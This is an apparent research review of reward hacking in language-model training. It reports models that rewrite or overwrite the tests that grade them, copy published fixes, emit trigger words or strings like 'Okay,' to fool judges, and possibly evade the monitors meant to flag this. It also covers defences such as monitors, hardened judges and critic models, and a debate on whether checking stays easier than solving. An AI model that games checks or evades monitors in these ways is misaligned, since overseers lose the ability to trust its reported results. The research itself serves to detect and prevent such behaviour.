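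In this experiment, random error reduced the true reward about as much as gaming did. A developer would have been more likely to notice the random error, because it lowered the score, whereas gaming produced a score of 0.974. The harm from random error also depended on the training method. In an earlier version that did not limit the size of each update, the same 15% noise reduced the true reward to 0.083.

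A learned judge isn't always gamed, as one training run showed, although the team had expected trouble. The judge, Claude Haiku, read each explanation and listed the features it cited, a job that a fixed program did in the exact verifier. Early in training, the judge's scores were too generous, at 0.884 when the true reward was 0.731, which suggested that the model would exploit it. In the audit, however, the judge had a selection error of only 0.090 and tended to be slightly harsh. The true reward finished at 0.865, close to the average of 0.871 for two runs with the exact verifier. The team trained against the judge only once, on a task where its work was closer to extracting facts than to judging quality.

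They also looked for a formula for the damage, meaning the true reward lost compared with training on the exact verifier:

damage ≈ β × *s* × *u*

Here *s* is the selection error and *u* is the share of training steps in which attempts at the same problem earned different rewards. The constant β was 1.81 for verifiers that scored too high and 0.77 for those that scored too low, so scoring too high did about 2.3 times as much damage for the same amount of misranking that reached the model. The team's explanation is that scoring too high rewards a bad habit that the model can adopt, whereas scoring too low mostly wastes good attempts.

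The formula fitted 13 runs well, but the team did the audit behind it after those runs had finished. When the team repeated the work with different software and models, the constants shrank to 0.565 and 0.175. Generous verifiers still seemed to do more damage, though the estimate of how much more ranged from no difference to ten times. The verifier that checked only whether the cited features were enough did harm in all ten repeat runs, but the harm was only between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with 0.218 originally. None of the explanations the team tested, such as numerical precision and the number of trained parameters, accounted for the smaller effect.

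The audit can indicate which kind of failure to expect, but not yet how bad it will be. All the trained models had about four billion parameters, and the training results come from a single family of synthetic tasks. Training on 14 real access policies didn't produce a usable test because the explanations were too easy. On those policies, the padded model cited almost every feature and got the highest overall score of any version tested, because the scoring formula favoured citing too much. A reward can therefore be calculated exactly and still be a poor measure if its designers combine the wrong quantities.

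### The same flaw, different models

If gaming depends on finding the verifier's error, the same faulty verifier should affect different models differently. Egashira's "python" verifier had this effect. An instruction-tuned model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, never wrote "python" during training and learned almost as well as with an accurate verifier. But when the verifier accepted approximate numbers, the same model did worse than the others, possibly because it could already produce such numbers. Its accuracy collapsed at every tolerance except the tightest, 0.01%.

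*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave models a task with a flaw that any of them could have used. The task is based on a number game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model receives two short files, one for its expression and one containing the test. It can solve the problem, but it can also change the target or rewrite the test to approve everything. Training rewarded passing the test and following a basic format, and the researchers separately checked whether the model had solved the original problem.

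Six of the eight trained models did not learn to cheat and got better at the real task. The two that cheated were both versions of Qwen2.5. This doesn't refute premise 5, which says that false positives are easier to reach than real solutions. The exploit takes only a few characters, but the other six models may never have tried editing the test, in which case training could not have rewarded them for it.

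Before the reward training, the researchers then trained the six honest models to imitate worked solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini that had passed the test. About 1.2% of the 15,599 solutions cheated, or fewer than 200. That was enough for Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, which went on to cheat in 80% to 90% of attempts at their peak, while their real performance declined. Llama-3.1-8B and most of the smaller models still hardly ever cheated.

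More examples of cheating reduced some of that resistance. Llama-3.2-3B cheated in fewer than 20% of attempts after training on the original examples, but eventually in about 80% when 5% of a smaller set of 2,000 examples showed cheating. The examples also seem to have influenced how models cheated. A Qwen model that learned from rewards alone always changed the target to a number it could reach, whereas Qwen2.5-7B, which had seen the examples, almost always rewrote the test.

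The verifier stayed the same, but the examples that Khalifa's team supplied probably made the exploit more common when reward training began. This starting frequency is one of the two factors that Egashira's team identified. In *Right in the Right Way* (2026), which used the same task, a model trained only on the test result quickly learned to exploit the test. Adding a second reward, learned from examples, kept cheating to a minimum even though 10% of those examples contained cheating.

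Models also need enough skill to benefit from an exploit. In the replication by Arunkumar and colleagues, the verifier that did not detect padding did almost no harm to a version of Phi-3.5-mini that began with a true reward of 0.672. After more preliminary training had raised that starting reward to 0.764, the same verifier reduced its true reward by 0.087.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 finished models on multi-step tasks with software tools, such as processing data, reconstructing files and making programs faster. Gupta and Joshi report that the models used exploits in 0% to 22.3% of attempts, depending on the model. Thaman also compared two related DeepSeek models and found that R1-Zero, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, exploited the tasks far more than DeepSeek-V3. This supports a link between reinforcement learning and exploits but doesn't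 prove that the training caused them, because the two models may differ in other ways.

Access to the grader mattered as well. Closing off the exploits in the benchmark reduced their rate from 6.5% to 0.8%. The share of tasks that models completed correctly didn't fall, though the low initial exploit rate left little room for a large effect.

Chance can affect whether a model games a check, even when the model and the verifier stay the same. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment with a learned judge that approved or rejected answers to MATH problems. In five of ten otherwise identical runs, the model collapsed, mostly into empty answers, and this behaviour became fixed within about 170 steps. They also report a study that planted eight biases in a judge. Models exploited six of them and left two unused. Exploitation took between 68 and 478 steps, so a short trial may end before gaming appears.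 It took longer when the bias had less to do with the task.

### When honest reward is scarce

A model that rarely succeeds honestly has more to gain from an exploit. In Countdown-Code, o4-mini occasionally cheated when it could not find a correct solution, by changing the test or making it return a pass. It was not being trained at the time, but its outputs formed a set of examples in which cheating was associated with the hardest problems.

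Gupta and Joshi describe a study by Wu and Tang that followed the same tendency during training. This is the study in which Phi-4-mini learned to overwrite the program that graded its code. The model's early attempts to cheat failed and it went back to trying to solve the problems, but later it found a way to cheat that worked. It returned to cheating most readily when honest solutions earned little reward.

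Suppose an exploit passes half the time. It is a bad choice if honest attempts succeed 85% of the time, but if they succeed only 5% of the time, the exploit passes ten times as often. Egashira's models ignored the "python" trigger when it worked only half the time, but they were learning sums they could master. On a task that stayed beyond them, the same trigger might have remained worth using throughout training. That prediction still needs a direct test, which could keep the trigger the same and vary only the difficulty of the sums.

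### Refuted or refined?

These results refute the gap argument if "weaker" means less accurate. Egashira's one-sided tolerance had a lower error rate than the two-sided one but did more damage. The "python" verifier accepted every correct answer and, at first, few wrong ones, yet it destroyed the model's ability to add. A verifier that accepted half of wrong answers at random lowered Qwen's score by only three points.

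The argument holds in a narrower form, in which premise 4 depends on both the verifier and the system. Gaming becomes likely when the system already produces an exploit occasionally, the verifier accepts it nearly every time, and it works across many problems and earns more reward than honest attempts. How much gaming harms the intended task depends on whether the exploit can coexist with real solutions. A model that says "Certainly" and adds correctly 64% of the time collects undeserved reward, but it is also three times as accurate as it was before training. The original argument allows only discovery or gaming, whereas this model did some real learning while also gaming the verifier.

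The prediction about discovery does not need the same revision. A sound verifier for the intended task has no false positives for a system to find, however that system tends to behave.

Stated this way, premise 4 is no longer true by definition, because developers can measure some of its conditions before training. They can sample the untrained model, look for wrong answers that pass and check whether those answers share a feature. Zhang's advance measurement was a version of this, though a sample can miss rare exploits. If an exploit appears once in 10,000 attempts, a sample of 1,000 will miss it about 90% of the time, while a training run with millions of attempts will produce it hundreds of times. Developers may also change the starting frequency without noticing, as Khalifa's team did when they kept every example that passed the test.

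The evidence is also narrower than 58 studies might suggest. Gupta and Joshi count 46 that trained a model, and 44 of those used a Qwen model. In Countdown-Code, the worst cheating after the original examples came from Qwen models, while Llama-3.1-8B was more resistant. Some of what looks like a general rule about verifiers may therefore reflect how one family of models behaves.

In this account, the gap between solving and checking matters only indirectly. Every verifier in the arithmetic experiment took trivial work, yet accuracy ranged from near-perfect to almost zero. But tasks with a wide gap are often ones where honest attempts rarely succeed. With few honest successes, a system is more likely to come to rely on a flaw that would do little harm on easy problems.

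## Does a better check turn gaming into real solutions?

Much of the evidence so far compares tasks, such as chess and essay writing, that differ in many ways besides their verifiers. A stronger test is to replace a flawed verifier with a better one while keeping the model and task the same. Egashira's team did the reverse by planting faults in a working verifier. Repairing a flawed verifier is closer to what developers have to do, and the result is harder to predict because a repair could stop the gaming without producing more real solutions.

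### Trains with new names

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) ran this test on logic puzzles. Each puzzle describes some trains and their cars, with details such as a car's colour, and labels every train eastbound or westbound. The model has to write a short logical rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car".

The original verifier applied the model's answer to the trains in the puzzle and checked that every train got the right label. Some models passed without finding a rule. GPT-5-mini answered one puzzle by individually listing trains 0 through 9 as eastbound. GPT-5's answer looked more like a rule, saying that a train is eastbound if it includes any car from a list of named cars.

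This verifier was deterministic, needed little compute, and used no learned judge. It judged the labels correctly, but the designers had made a specification error. They wanted a rule, but the program tested only the labels.

The better verifier gives every train and car a new name, keeps colours and other attributes the same, and tests the same answer again. The rule about red cars still works, but a list of the old names matches nothing. An answer that passes the original check but fails the renamed one is therefore a false positive. Renaming takes very little compute.

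Helff's team first tested finished models on 1,000 puzzles at 20 levels of difficulty. GPT-5-nano produced 368 false positives, and the larger GPT-5 produced four. Across all models, 458 false positives came from the ten harder levels and 40 from the ten easier ones, which is what we would expect if models turn to an exploit when they rarely succeed honestly. GPT-5-mini produced none at its lowest reasoning setting, 32 at the middle one and more than 80 at the highest.

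Models trained without RLVR produced no false positives, so Helff and colleagues conclude that the behaviour is specific to RLVR-trained models. Their evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests, because they had to assume how OpenAI trained its models. The training of the three OLMo models is public, and two of them produced no false positives even though they were trained with RLVR. The third, OLMo-3.1 32B, had a longer period of RLVR than its predecessor and produced 13.

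Their training experiment is better evidence. They trained two copies of a seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on the puzzles for about 500 steps with the same settings, rewarding one with the original check and the other with the renamed check. The first model's scores on both checks rose together until about step 250. After that, its score on the original check kept rising while its score on the renamed check levelled off, and the two ended about 3.5 points apart on a scale with a maximum of 10. The second model's scores on the two checks stayed almost equal throughout.

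Since only the check differed, the original check very probably caused the gaming, although the team trained just one model with each. The result is weaker evidence that the better check led to real solutions. A model that solved no puzzles would also score equally on both checks, so the second model's equal scores don't show how much it improved at finding rules.

The renamed check isn't sound for the whole task either. A model could describe each eastbound train by all its attributes and join the descriptions with "or". Like a list of names, that answer isn't a general rule, but both checks would accept it, so the gap between them could not reveal it.

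### Watching how agents reach their answers

Tests for coding agents normally examine only the finished code, so an agent that copies a published fix gets full reward. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes four kinds of verifier that the team used to train Alibaba's Qwen models, beginning with test suites for real software problems. The team had removed later changes from the projects' histories and blocked internet access where a task didn't need it. Agents still retrieved the solution in about 4% of attempts, and 72% of those attempts passed, compared with 60% overall. Agents tampered with the grading program more often, in 8% of attempts, but only 41% of those attempts passed.

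The team then added a monitor that checks each attempt's commands, network access and edited files for suspicious patterns, such as opening the web page that contains the original fix. Matching attempts receive a penalty. After each stretch of training, a reviewing model searches recent attempts for new tricks, and the team adds recurring ones to the monitor's patterns.

The results below are averages over three versions of SWE-bench, as shares of all attempts.

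| | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests and not flagged | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed the tests but flagged | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed the tests in total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The share of passing attempts that were flagged therefore fell from about 42% to under 1%. The paper's introduction credits both the monitor and a filter that removes faulty tasks, but this comparison tested only the monitor.

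The team counted an attempt as gaming if its own monitor flagged it, and the same monitor had supplied the penalty during training. Flagged attempts would fall if the model had stopped copying fixes, but also if it had learned to copy them in ways the monitor misses. An independent test could cut off access to the fixes altogether, as blocking GitHub did for SWE-bench Pro.

The rise in unflagged passes is more encouraging. If the model had only stopped using shortcuts, the total pass rate would have fallen to about 40%, but it fell only to 61%. But the 20-point increase in unflagged passes probably overstates how much the model's ability improved. The model trained without the monitor may have been able to solve some of the tasks for which it looked up the answer, but flagged passes counted as failures. The evidence is stronger that the monitor changed how the model passed the tests than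 that it made the model a much better programmer.

The Qwen team separately tested the task filter, in which a judge model explores each task's software and checks whether the instructions are clear and the tests match them. Some tests did not match the instructions at all, and one kind required the code to reproduce a spelling mistake. Training on the filtered tasks improved results on two of the three benchmarks and made little difference on SWE-bench Verified. Tasks that a model never solved were much more likely to be faulty than tasks it usually solved. Some problems that look too hard for a model may therefore have a verifier that rejects correct solutions.

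For web pages, the team replaced a static judge, which looked at code and screenshots, with an interactive one that uses the page. A planning model writes a list of actions, such as clicking a button or filling in a form. A browser carries them out, and the judge grades the recording. When static judges supplied the reward, the model being trained learned to write longer and longer code, which raised its score. With the interactive judge, code length stayed stable and test scores were higher.

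The team also used the interactive judge to choose the best of four pages for each request, then trained a model on the chosen pages. The model's score on a benchmark graded by people rose from 78 to 84. This is some evidence for the judge's verdicts, and it is more direct than the support the coding results give the monitor. However, the team compared the trained model with the same model before this training, not with one trained on a static judge's choices.

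### Hardening a judge

Another way to repair a learned judge is to find inputs that fool it and train it to reject them. Li, Wu and Liu (*AdvJudge-Zero*, 2025) did this for judges that compare an answer with a reference and reply "Yes" or "No". They used each judge's own predictions to generate short, likely pieces of text, substituted each piece for the answer, and kept those that changed a correct "No" to "Yes". These were often ordinary words that a model in training might well produce. Submitting just "Okay," fooled Qwen3-30B on 85% of the MATH problems they tried.

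This is close to a worst case, since the text replaces the whole answer. Adding the same pieces of text to the end of a genuine but wrong solution fooled the Qwen and Gemma judges at most 23% of the time.

The team hardened the Qwen3-30B judge by training it on 10,000 examples. Half were correct answers, and the other half included ordinary wrong answers and the text that had fooled judges. They then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on 500 MATH problems, using the original judge in ten runs and the hardened judge in another ten.

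| Average over ten runs | Original judge | Hardened judge |
|---|---|---|
| False positives among 8,000 answers | 655 | 42 |
| Accepted answers that were correct | 52.5% | 87.9% |
| All answers that were correct | 15.4% | 19.0% |
| Runs with at least 200 false positives | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Here a better verifier reduced gaming and increased correct answers, with the model and problems unchanged. Correct answers rose by only 3.6 points, and the researchers treat this as evidence of an improvement but not of its size, because a simple program identified correct answers by matching text and numbers. On a set of school arithmetic problems, three of ten runs with the original judge produced many false positives, while none did with the hardened judge.

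The repair also reduced an exploit the team hadn't targeted. Most false positives under the original judge were empty answers. Across the 20 runs with each judge on the two problem sets, accepted empty answers fell from 11,594 to 74.

Hardening was less reliable with Omni-Judge, a judge based on a Llama model. Li's team trained it on texts that had fooled other Llama models, then tested it on texts that had fooled models from different families. The table shows the share of questions on which at least one of 572 unfamiliar texts fooled the judge.

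| Text used to harden Omni-Judge | Questions where unfamiliar text got through | Correct answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled from all 265 examples as they came | 32.25% | 100% |
| All 265 examples, balanced across nine types | 10.00% | 100% |
| Five examples, each of a different type | 1.25% | 83.5% |
| Ten examples covering all nine types | 3.99% | 100% |
| Fifty examples, mostly of two types | 99.92% | 100% |

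Without any hardening, the figure was 30.42%. Ordinary sampling therefore gave no protection against unfamiliar text, although it stopped all the examples the judge had trained on. Variety mattered more than quantity. A developer who looked only at false positives would have chosen a judge that rejected about one correct answer in six. The team trained only one judge with each recipe, so small differences between the rows may be due to chance.

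A judge can withstand such an attack and still be gamed in training. A judge called general-verifier approved the discovered text on fewer than 4% of questions in each of four test sets, far less often than the general-purpose judges. When Li and colleagues used it to train the small model, all five runs ended in gaming. The model submitted unfinished solutions with no answer, and the judge made up the missing answer and approved it. The search had tried short strings in place of a solution, so it was unlikely to find this error.

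### Training the verifier as well

A developer can also keep training the verifier on whatever fools it. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) tried an early version of this on school mathematics problems. They trained a large model, the prover, against a much smaller verifier. They instructed the prover to be either helpful, giving correct solutions that convince the verifier, or sneaky, giving wrong solutions that convince it.

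Training goes in rounds. A fresh copy of the verifier learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, using examples from the provers of earlier rounds. The prover then trains against this verifier. Let *V* be the verifier's score for a solution minus its average score for a group of solutions to the same problem. In the most successful version,

reward = *V* if *V* is positive and the solution suits the role
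reward = −*V* if *V* is positive and the solution doesn't suit the role
reward = −1 otherwise

The helpful prover's role is to produce correct solutions and the sneaky prover's is to produce wrong ones, so the sneaky prover searches for wrong solutions that the verifier accepts. These false positives become training examples in the next round. Moya's audits also look for false positives, but among the answers that ordinary training produces.

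The verifiers became harder to fool. Kirchner's team attacked them with separately trained provers, which generally needed more training to succeed against verifiers from later rounds. When the verifier's initial training used a hundredth as much computing as the prover's, no attack on a verifier from after the first round succeeded within 8,000 steps. When it used a thousandth as much, some attacks succeeded until the fourth round.

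A verifier can therefore be much less capable than the system it checks and still resist it for a long time, which is further evidence against reading "weaker" in premise 4 as "less capable". However, training became unstable when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth of the prover's budget, and a verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust over the rounds. The researchers suggest that a prover of the same size can more easily predict its verifier's mistakes, though they had not tuned the settings for each size.

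The game was meant to make solutions easier to check, but it still needed an answer key to reward the prover. When the team rewarded a prover only for correct answers, it reached higher accuracy, but people with 45 seconds per solution became worse at judging its work. The helpful prover's solutions stayed about as easy to judge as the original model's, but they were correct less often than those of the prover rewarded only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax. They expected the method to be less useful where known answers are too expensive to collect, and did not test whether its benefits carry over to such tasks.

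### One claim at a time

*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that uses an outside source to settle disputes between the two models. One of its tests is writing short biographies. An eight-sentence biography contains about 30 separate claims, so checking them all takes many lookups. After one model writes the biography, a second model, called the critic, picks the claim most likely to be wrong, and a validator checks that claim against Wikipedia. If the claim is false, the critic earns 1 and the writer 0. If it is true, the scores are reversed.

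One check can stand in for 30 because a biography is fully correct only if its worst claim is true. If *R* is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one,

*R*(whole biography) = the smallest *R* among its claims

A perfect critic would always find a false claim if there was one, so checking only the claim it picked would give the same verdict as checking every claim. A real critic misses some false claims, but training rewards it for finding the errors that the writer currently makes. The critic could also cheat by making up a claim that isn't in the biography, so the validator first confirms that the claim appears in the sentence the critic named.

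Before training, 65.3% of the claims Qwen3-8B made in these biographies were true. This rose to 88.9% with the critic, compared with 86.7% when the team checked every claim and 72.3% with a fixed reward model. The critic's method needed 76,800 checks, while checking every claim needed 438,949. The average number of false claims in a biography fell from about 12 to 3, while the number of true ones rose slightly, from 22.5 to 24.3, so the writer had not just learned to say less. However, the same fact-checking system supplied the reward and measured the result, so any errors in it that the writer learned to exploit would also raise the final score.

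Experiments with the smaller Qwen3-4B tested the method with parts missing. Random verdicts from the validator left the model slightly less accurate than before training. When the critic was frozen so that it stopped learning, 82.5% of the writer's claims were true, compared with 81.7% when the critic kept learning. But the writer trained with the frozen critic made only 17.8 true claims per biography, down from 19.6 before training, while the other writer made 21.6. The percentages alone make the frozen critic look better, even though its writer improved its score partly by leaving things out.

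For programming, the critic proposes an input on which the program is likely to fail. The validator compares the program's output with that of a reference program written by a language model and filtered with the original tests. Over three rounds, the share of a frozen critic's proposals that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9%, because its tests became minor variations of earlier ones and the programmer learned to avoid them. For a critic that kept learning, the share stayed above 39%. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct averaged 56.6 on a group of coding benchmarks after training with this critic, compared with 55.9 after training on a fixed set of tests and 55.1 before training.

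These gains in code are small, but the difference between the critics fits the earlier finding that exploits have to work reliably. An adaptive critic makes a new trick less reliable because the trick stops working once the critic learns to detect it. This works only if the validator can recognise the error, so Wu and colleagues still need a sound source of facts or a good reference program.

### The price of a stricter check

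Closing off exploits doesn't always reduce the number of correct answers, and task completion did not fall in Thaman's hardened environments. But closing them off takes work, as preparing an answer key does, and a change that seems stricter can make the verifier less accurate.

The Qwen team built a coding agent to verify whole programs written from a description. The agent lists the program's required features, tests them and gives a score. Early versions often read the code without running it. Others fixed the program's bugs before grading it, or explained away failed tests. The team rewrote the instructions several times and checked each version against the original projects' test suites, using up to four programs for each of 104 tasks. The share of tasks on which the verifier picked the best program rose from 57.9% to 67.4%, but fell to 59.6% with a further version that had longer lists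 of rules and forbidden commands.

Asking the people who requested the work avoids some of these problems, but they rarely give a clear verdict. In more than 125,000 conversations between the company's software engineers and a coding assistant, only 3.5% of the engineers' messages after the opening request approved of the assistant's work, 20% objected to it, and the rest were neutral. A language model classified the messages, so the reward still depended on a learned judge. Training on the conversations with these labels raised the score on SWE-bench Verified to 59.8%, compared with 54.2% for training on the same conversations without them.

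A monitor or critic also has to be updated throughout training. The Qwen team expect this to remain necessary, arguing that no fixed reward stays effective as models become more capable.

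## Will checking stay easier than solving as systems grow stronger?

The repairs in the previous section all relied on a way to detect wrong answers, such as a program that renames trains, a Wikipedia lookup or a reviewing model. Developers will need such checks for stronger systems too, and the gap argument rests on the assumption that they can have them because judging an answer is easier than finding one. The Qwen team think this relationship is already reversing in coding, and other researchers doubt that judging was ever easier in general.

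### A program that halts

John Wentworth, who researches how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, raised this doubt in a 2022 post, *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. He argued that people who think checking is easier than solving usually have in mind NP, a class that contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. In his view, they can conclude only that checking is easier than solving when checking is easy.

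His counterexample is the task of writing a computer program that eventually halts rather than running forever. Solving it is trivial, since a single instruction to print "hello" is enough. But checking solutions is impossible in general, because no method can determine for every program whether it halts.

Several commenters replied that this comparison is uneven, because the writer can choose which program to write, while the checker has to handle every program. A program that prints "hello" is as easy to check as to write. One commenter suggested covering the simplest cases by accepting any program that has no loops and no functions that call themselves.

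Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, used a pile of sand to make a similar point. If someone asks for a pile more than six inches tall and receives one of 6.0000001 inches, confirming the height takes very precise instruments. But the person can ask for a taller pile. Likewise, someone who wants a program that halts can reject any program they can't confirm will halt.

Christiano's checker gives up completeness to keep soundness, so it rejects some correct work. In resampling, these false negatives only mean more attempts, but they are a bigger problem in training, because a system that rarely produces work the checker can follow will get almost no reward to learn from. Quality may also fall, as with the legibility tax that Kirchner's team found.

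### What NP leaves out

Sending work back to the solver is most useful when the solver can return it with evidence. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a certificate, which is evidence short enough to check in polynomial time. If the question is whether a sudoku has a solution, the completed grid is the certificate.

Another commenter's example shows how much the certificate matters. One can make a number that is the product of exactly two primes by multiplying two primes together. Someone who receives only the product has to factor it to check, and nobody has published a fast way to do that for very large numbers on an ordinary computer. If the primes come with the product, such as 13 and 17 with 221, the check is quick.

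One reply in the thread gives a more general defence of the assumption. Suppose the task is to answer a yes-or-no question, and the checker may use any method that is sound and complete. Checking then can't be harder than solving, because the checker can ignore the submitted evidence and run the solver's own method. The proof is correct, but it is little help to people overseeing a stronger AI system, because the solver's method is the system itself, which they want to check because they don't yet trust it.

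Many tasks people want done have no known short certificate, especially when success means that something is absent. One working attack shows that a program is insecure, but there is usually no comparably short proof that a large program has no security holes. In complexity theory, co-NP is the class of problems whose "no" answers have short certificates. A commenter compared this class to checking that a plan contains no hidden dangerous message. Decoding a message would prove that it is there, but failing to decode one proves little.

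The same product can have some properties that are easy to check and others that are hard to check. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives a website like Instagram as an example of something that takes engineers years to build but is quick to check. Checking is quick if it only covers whether pages load and photos upload. But a website should also be secure, and Wentworth argues that verifying that software is secure is harder than writing secure software. *LLM verification* (2025) similarly lists whether code passes a specific test as easy to verify and whether it fulfils a specification as hard to verify.

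Some tasks aren't defined precisely enough for complexity theory to apply. In a comment on Wentworth's later post *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, a reader gives the example of choosing the best fridge according to your own long-term values, a choice you can't easily verify. The reader contrasts this with counting the ways to make a logical formula true. Trying every combination of true and false values and counting the ones that work can take a very long time, but the procedure is easy to describe.

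Even for tasks in NP, the theory covers only how much work checking takes, not whether a particular judge is accurate or whether a stronger solver's mistakes are harder to spot.

### When the solver hides the flaw

Wentworth replied that borderline cases like the sand pile were not his main concern. Checking gets hard when someone tries to deceive the checker, because the check must then work on every possible submission. Asking for a clearer solution may not help, since a deceptive solver will look for one that only seems clear.

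He applied this to Christiano's everyday examples. He argued that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers don't have to catch every mistake, and that catching fraud is easier than committing it only if some fraud can go undetected. Christiano replied that authors couldn't meet a standard of perfection either, and that people can delegate work to AI as long as fraud has a meaningful chance of being caught.

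Whether a meaningful chance is enough in training depends on the reward. Suppose a pass earns 1 and anything else earns 0. If the check catches an exploit with probability *c*, the exploit earns 1 − *c* on average, while honest attempts that succeed with probability *h* earn *h*. Honest work therefore pays better only if

*c* > 1 − *h*

On a task that the system solves honestly 5% of the time, the check has to catch more than 95% of exploits for honest work to earn more than exploiting. A penalty lowers that threshold. If a caught exploit loses 9 points, exploiting earns an average of (1 − *c*) − 9*c*, or 1 − 10*c*, where *c* is the fraction of exploits caught, so catching one in ten is enough. But the penalty requires a checker that can tell an exploit from an honest failure. The calculation also assumes that every exploit is equally likely to be caught. If one type always passes, as answers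 containing "python" did in Egashira's experiment, the penalty never applies to it and training moves the system towards it.

Christiano accepted that verifying arbitrary software is much harder than writing secure software. He explained that a defender has to search everywhere for a flaw that an attacker can hide in one place. But a flaw is quite easy to confirm once someone has pointed it out, he added, so AI systems could search for flaws and people could check what they report. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike, another AI safety researcher, makes the same argument about a model that writes an entire code base. People would miss many of the bugs, but if a second model points out possible ones, judging each report is much easier than finding the bug.

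The critic in *RLAC* worked like this. But one commenter on Wentworth's post objected that confirming and fixing reported flaws never shows that none are left. If the AI stops reporting problems, people still have to decide whether to believe there are none. Researchers had this difficulty with KataGo, whose defences kept failing against new attackers.

Christiano asked for an example of a vulnerability that is hard to confirm even after someone explains it. He had looked at some results from the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and thought laypeople could recognise the attacks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out. Wentworth replied that people would mostly fail to notice such counterexamples even if they were common, so not having seen any is very weak evidence that they are rare. He cited unreliable juries as indirect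 evidence that ordinary people can't always follow a correct criticism. Another commenter pointed out that juries may also go wrong because they misunderstand or ignore the legal standard.

Christiano's answer to the problem of unnoticed counterexamples is the most useful part of the exchange because it suggests experiments. Researchers can look for flaws that take an hour, ten hours or a hundred hours to confirm, and they can work in areas where the truth eventually becomes known. In security, for example, someone who claims to have found a hole can prove it by attacking the system. Wen's team ran their experiment in an area where the truth could be known, but nobody pointed out the errors to the people checking the answers. The experiment therefore tested unaided checking, not Christiano's claim about flaws that have been explained.

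Wentworth's and Christiano's views are closer than the title of Wentworth's post suggests. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth guesses that Christiano considers checking generally easy, which would make delegation workable in some deep and general sense, but he doesn't claim that Christiano would put it that way. In the earlier thread, Christiano said there are plenty of cases where checking isn't easier, but he was less sure that they matter for delegating work to AI.

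### Facts that models recognise but can't recall

Experiments can measure how the accuracy gap changes in particular models. Song and colleagues defined this gap as the improvement a model gets from filtering its own answers. A model gains nothing from filtering if it can't tell its good answers from its bad ones, as happened with the smaller models on sudoku, or if all its answers are already right. A model that is right 90% of the time can gain at most ten points. A shrinking gap may therefore mean that the model has become better at the task, so the gap needs to be interpreted alongside the model's accuracy.

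For factual questions, the gap often shrinks because the model learns to produce the answer. Davidson and colleagues tested recent models from OpenAI and Google on share prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024, which differ in how much has been written about them. The models could neither recall nor recognise facts with little coverage. They could recognise facts with more coverage but often not recall them, and they could do both for facts with the most coverage.

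GPT 5.4 gave the right score about half the time for basketball games from around 2013. When asked to check a score, it accepted the right one 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. Suppose two people disagree about a game's score, one of them is right, and each asks the model to confirm their score. If its two verdicts are independent, the model accepts only the right score in 70% of disputes, only the wrong score in 2.4%, and both or neither in the rest.

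The model could also filter its own answers. If the same rates applied, about 87% of the answers it accepted would be right, up from 50% without filtering. The real figure is probably lower, because models are usually worse at detecting their own mistakes.

Giving the models more time to reason made little difference to their recall or overall accuracy at checking. A second model isn't a fully independent check. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash were both more than 90% accurate on share prices, but they failed on the same questions over twice as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

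Training can also reverse the gap, leaving models better at answering a question than at checking answers to it. When Davidson's team changed the answer to an invented fact and trained models on the new version, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one. Recent commercial models showed a weaker form of this with the weekly American song chart. They were worse at rejecting a song that had held the same position in a neighbouring week than at rejecting a random song from the top ten.

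Training on unrelated facts had the opposite effect, sharply reducing recall while recognition declined more slowly. The order and content of a model's training therefore partly determine whether it checks a fact better than it recalls it, and a more capable model won't necessarily have a wider or narrower gap.

### Mistakes by stronger models

A developer usually has a particular judge and wants to know whether it will still work on the next model's answers. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with GPT-4o and 14 open models of 2 to 72 billion parameters. Each model answered problems in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning, and judged answers from all 15 models. The judges had no answer key. They wrote out their reasoning, then marked each answer correct or incorrect.

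To compare the models fairly, the team used only problems that every model had answered wrongly at least once, and showed the judges one wrong answer per model. In mathematics, the judge Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Nearly all the judges showed the same pattern in all three subjects. They accepted most correct answers, whichever model had written them.

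The team's case studies suggest that weak models' errors are easier for a judge to notice because these models often contradict themselves. A strong model may make one early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it, so the solution looks sound.

The table shows what these rejection rates would mean for someone using the judge as a filter. It assumes that the judge accepts every correct answer, and the accuracies before filtering are only illustrations.

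| Model that wrote the answers | Accuracy before filtering | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50% | 32% | 76% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50% | 83% | 55% |
| Qwen3-32B | 80% | 83% | 83% |

When the two models are equally accurate, the judge is far less useful for the stronger one. If the weaker model gets half the problems right, the stronger model has to get more than about 72% of them right before its filtered answers are more reliable than the weaker model's. Above that level, the user would get better answers from the stronger model, even though the judge contributed very little to them.

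The study also shows that a weaker model can nearly match a stronger one when the same judge filters both models' answers. On fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-27B was 10.3 points more accurate than Gemma2-9B. After GPT-4o filtered their answers, the difference was 2.5 points.

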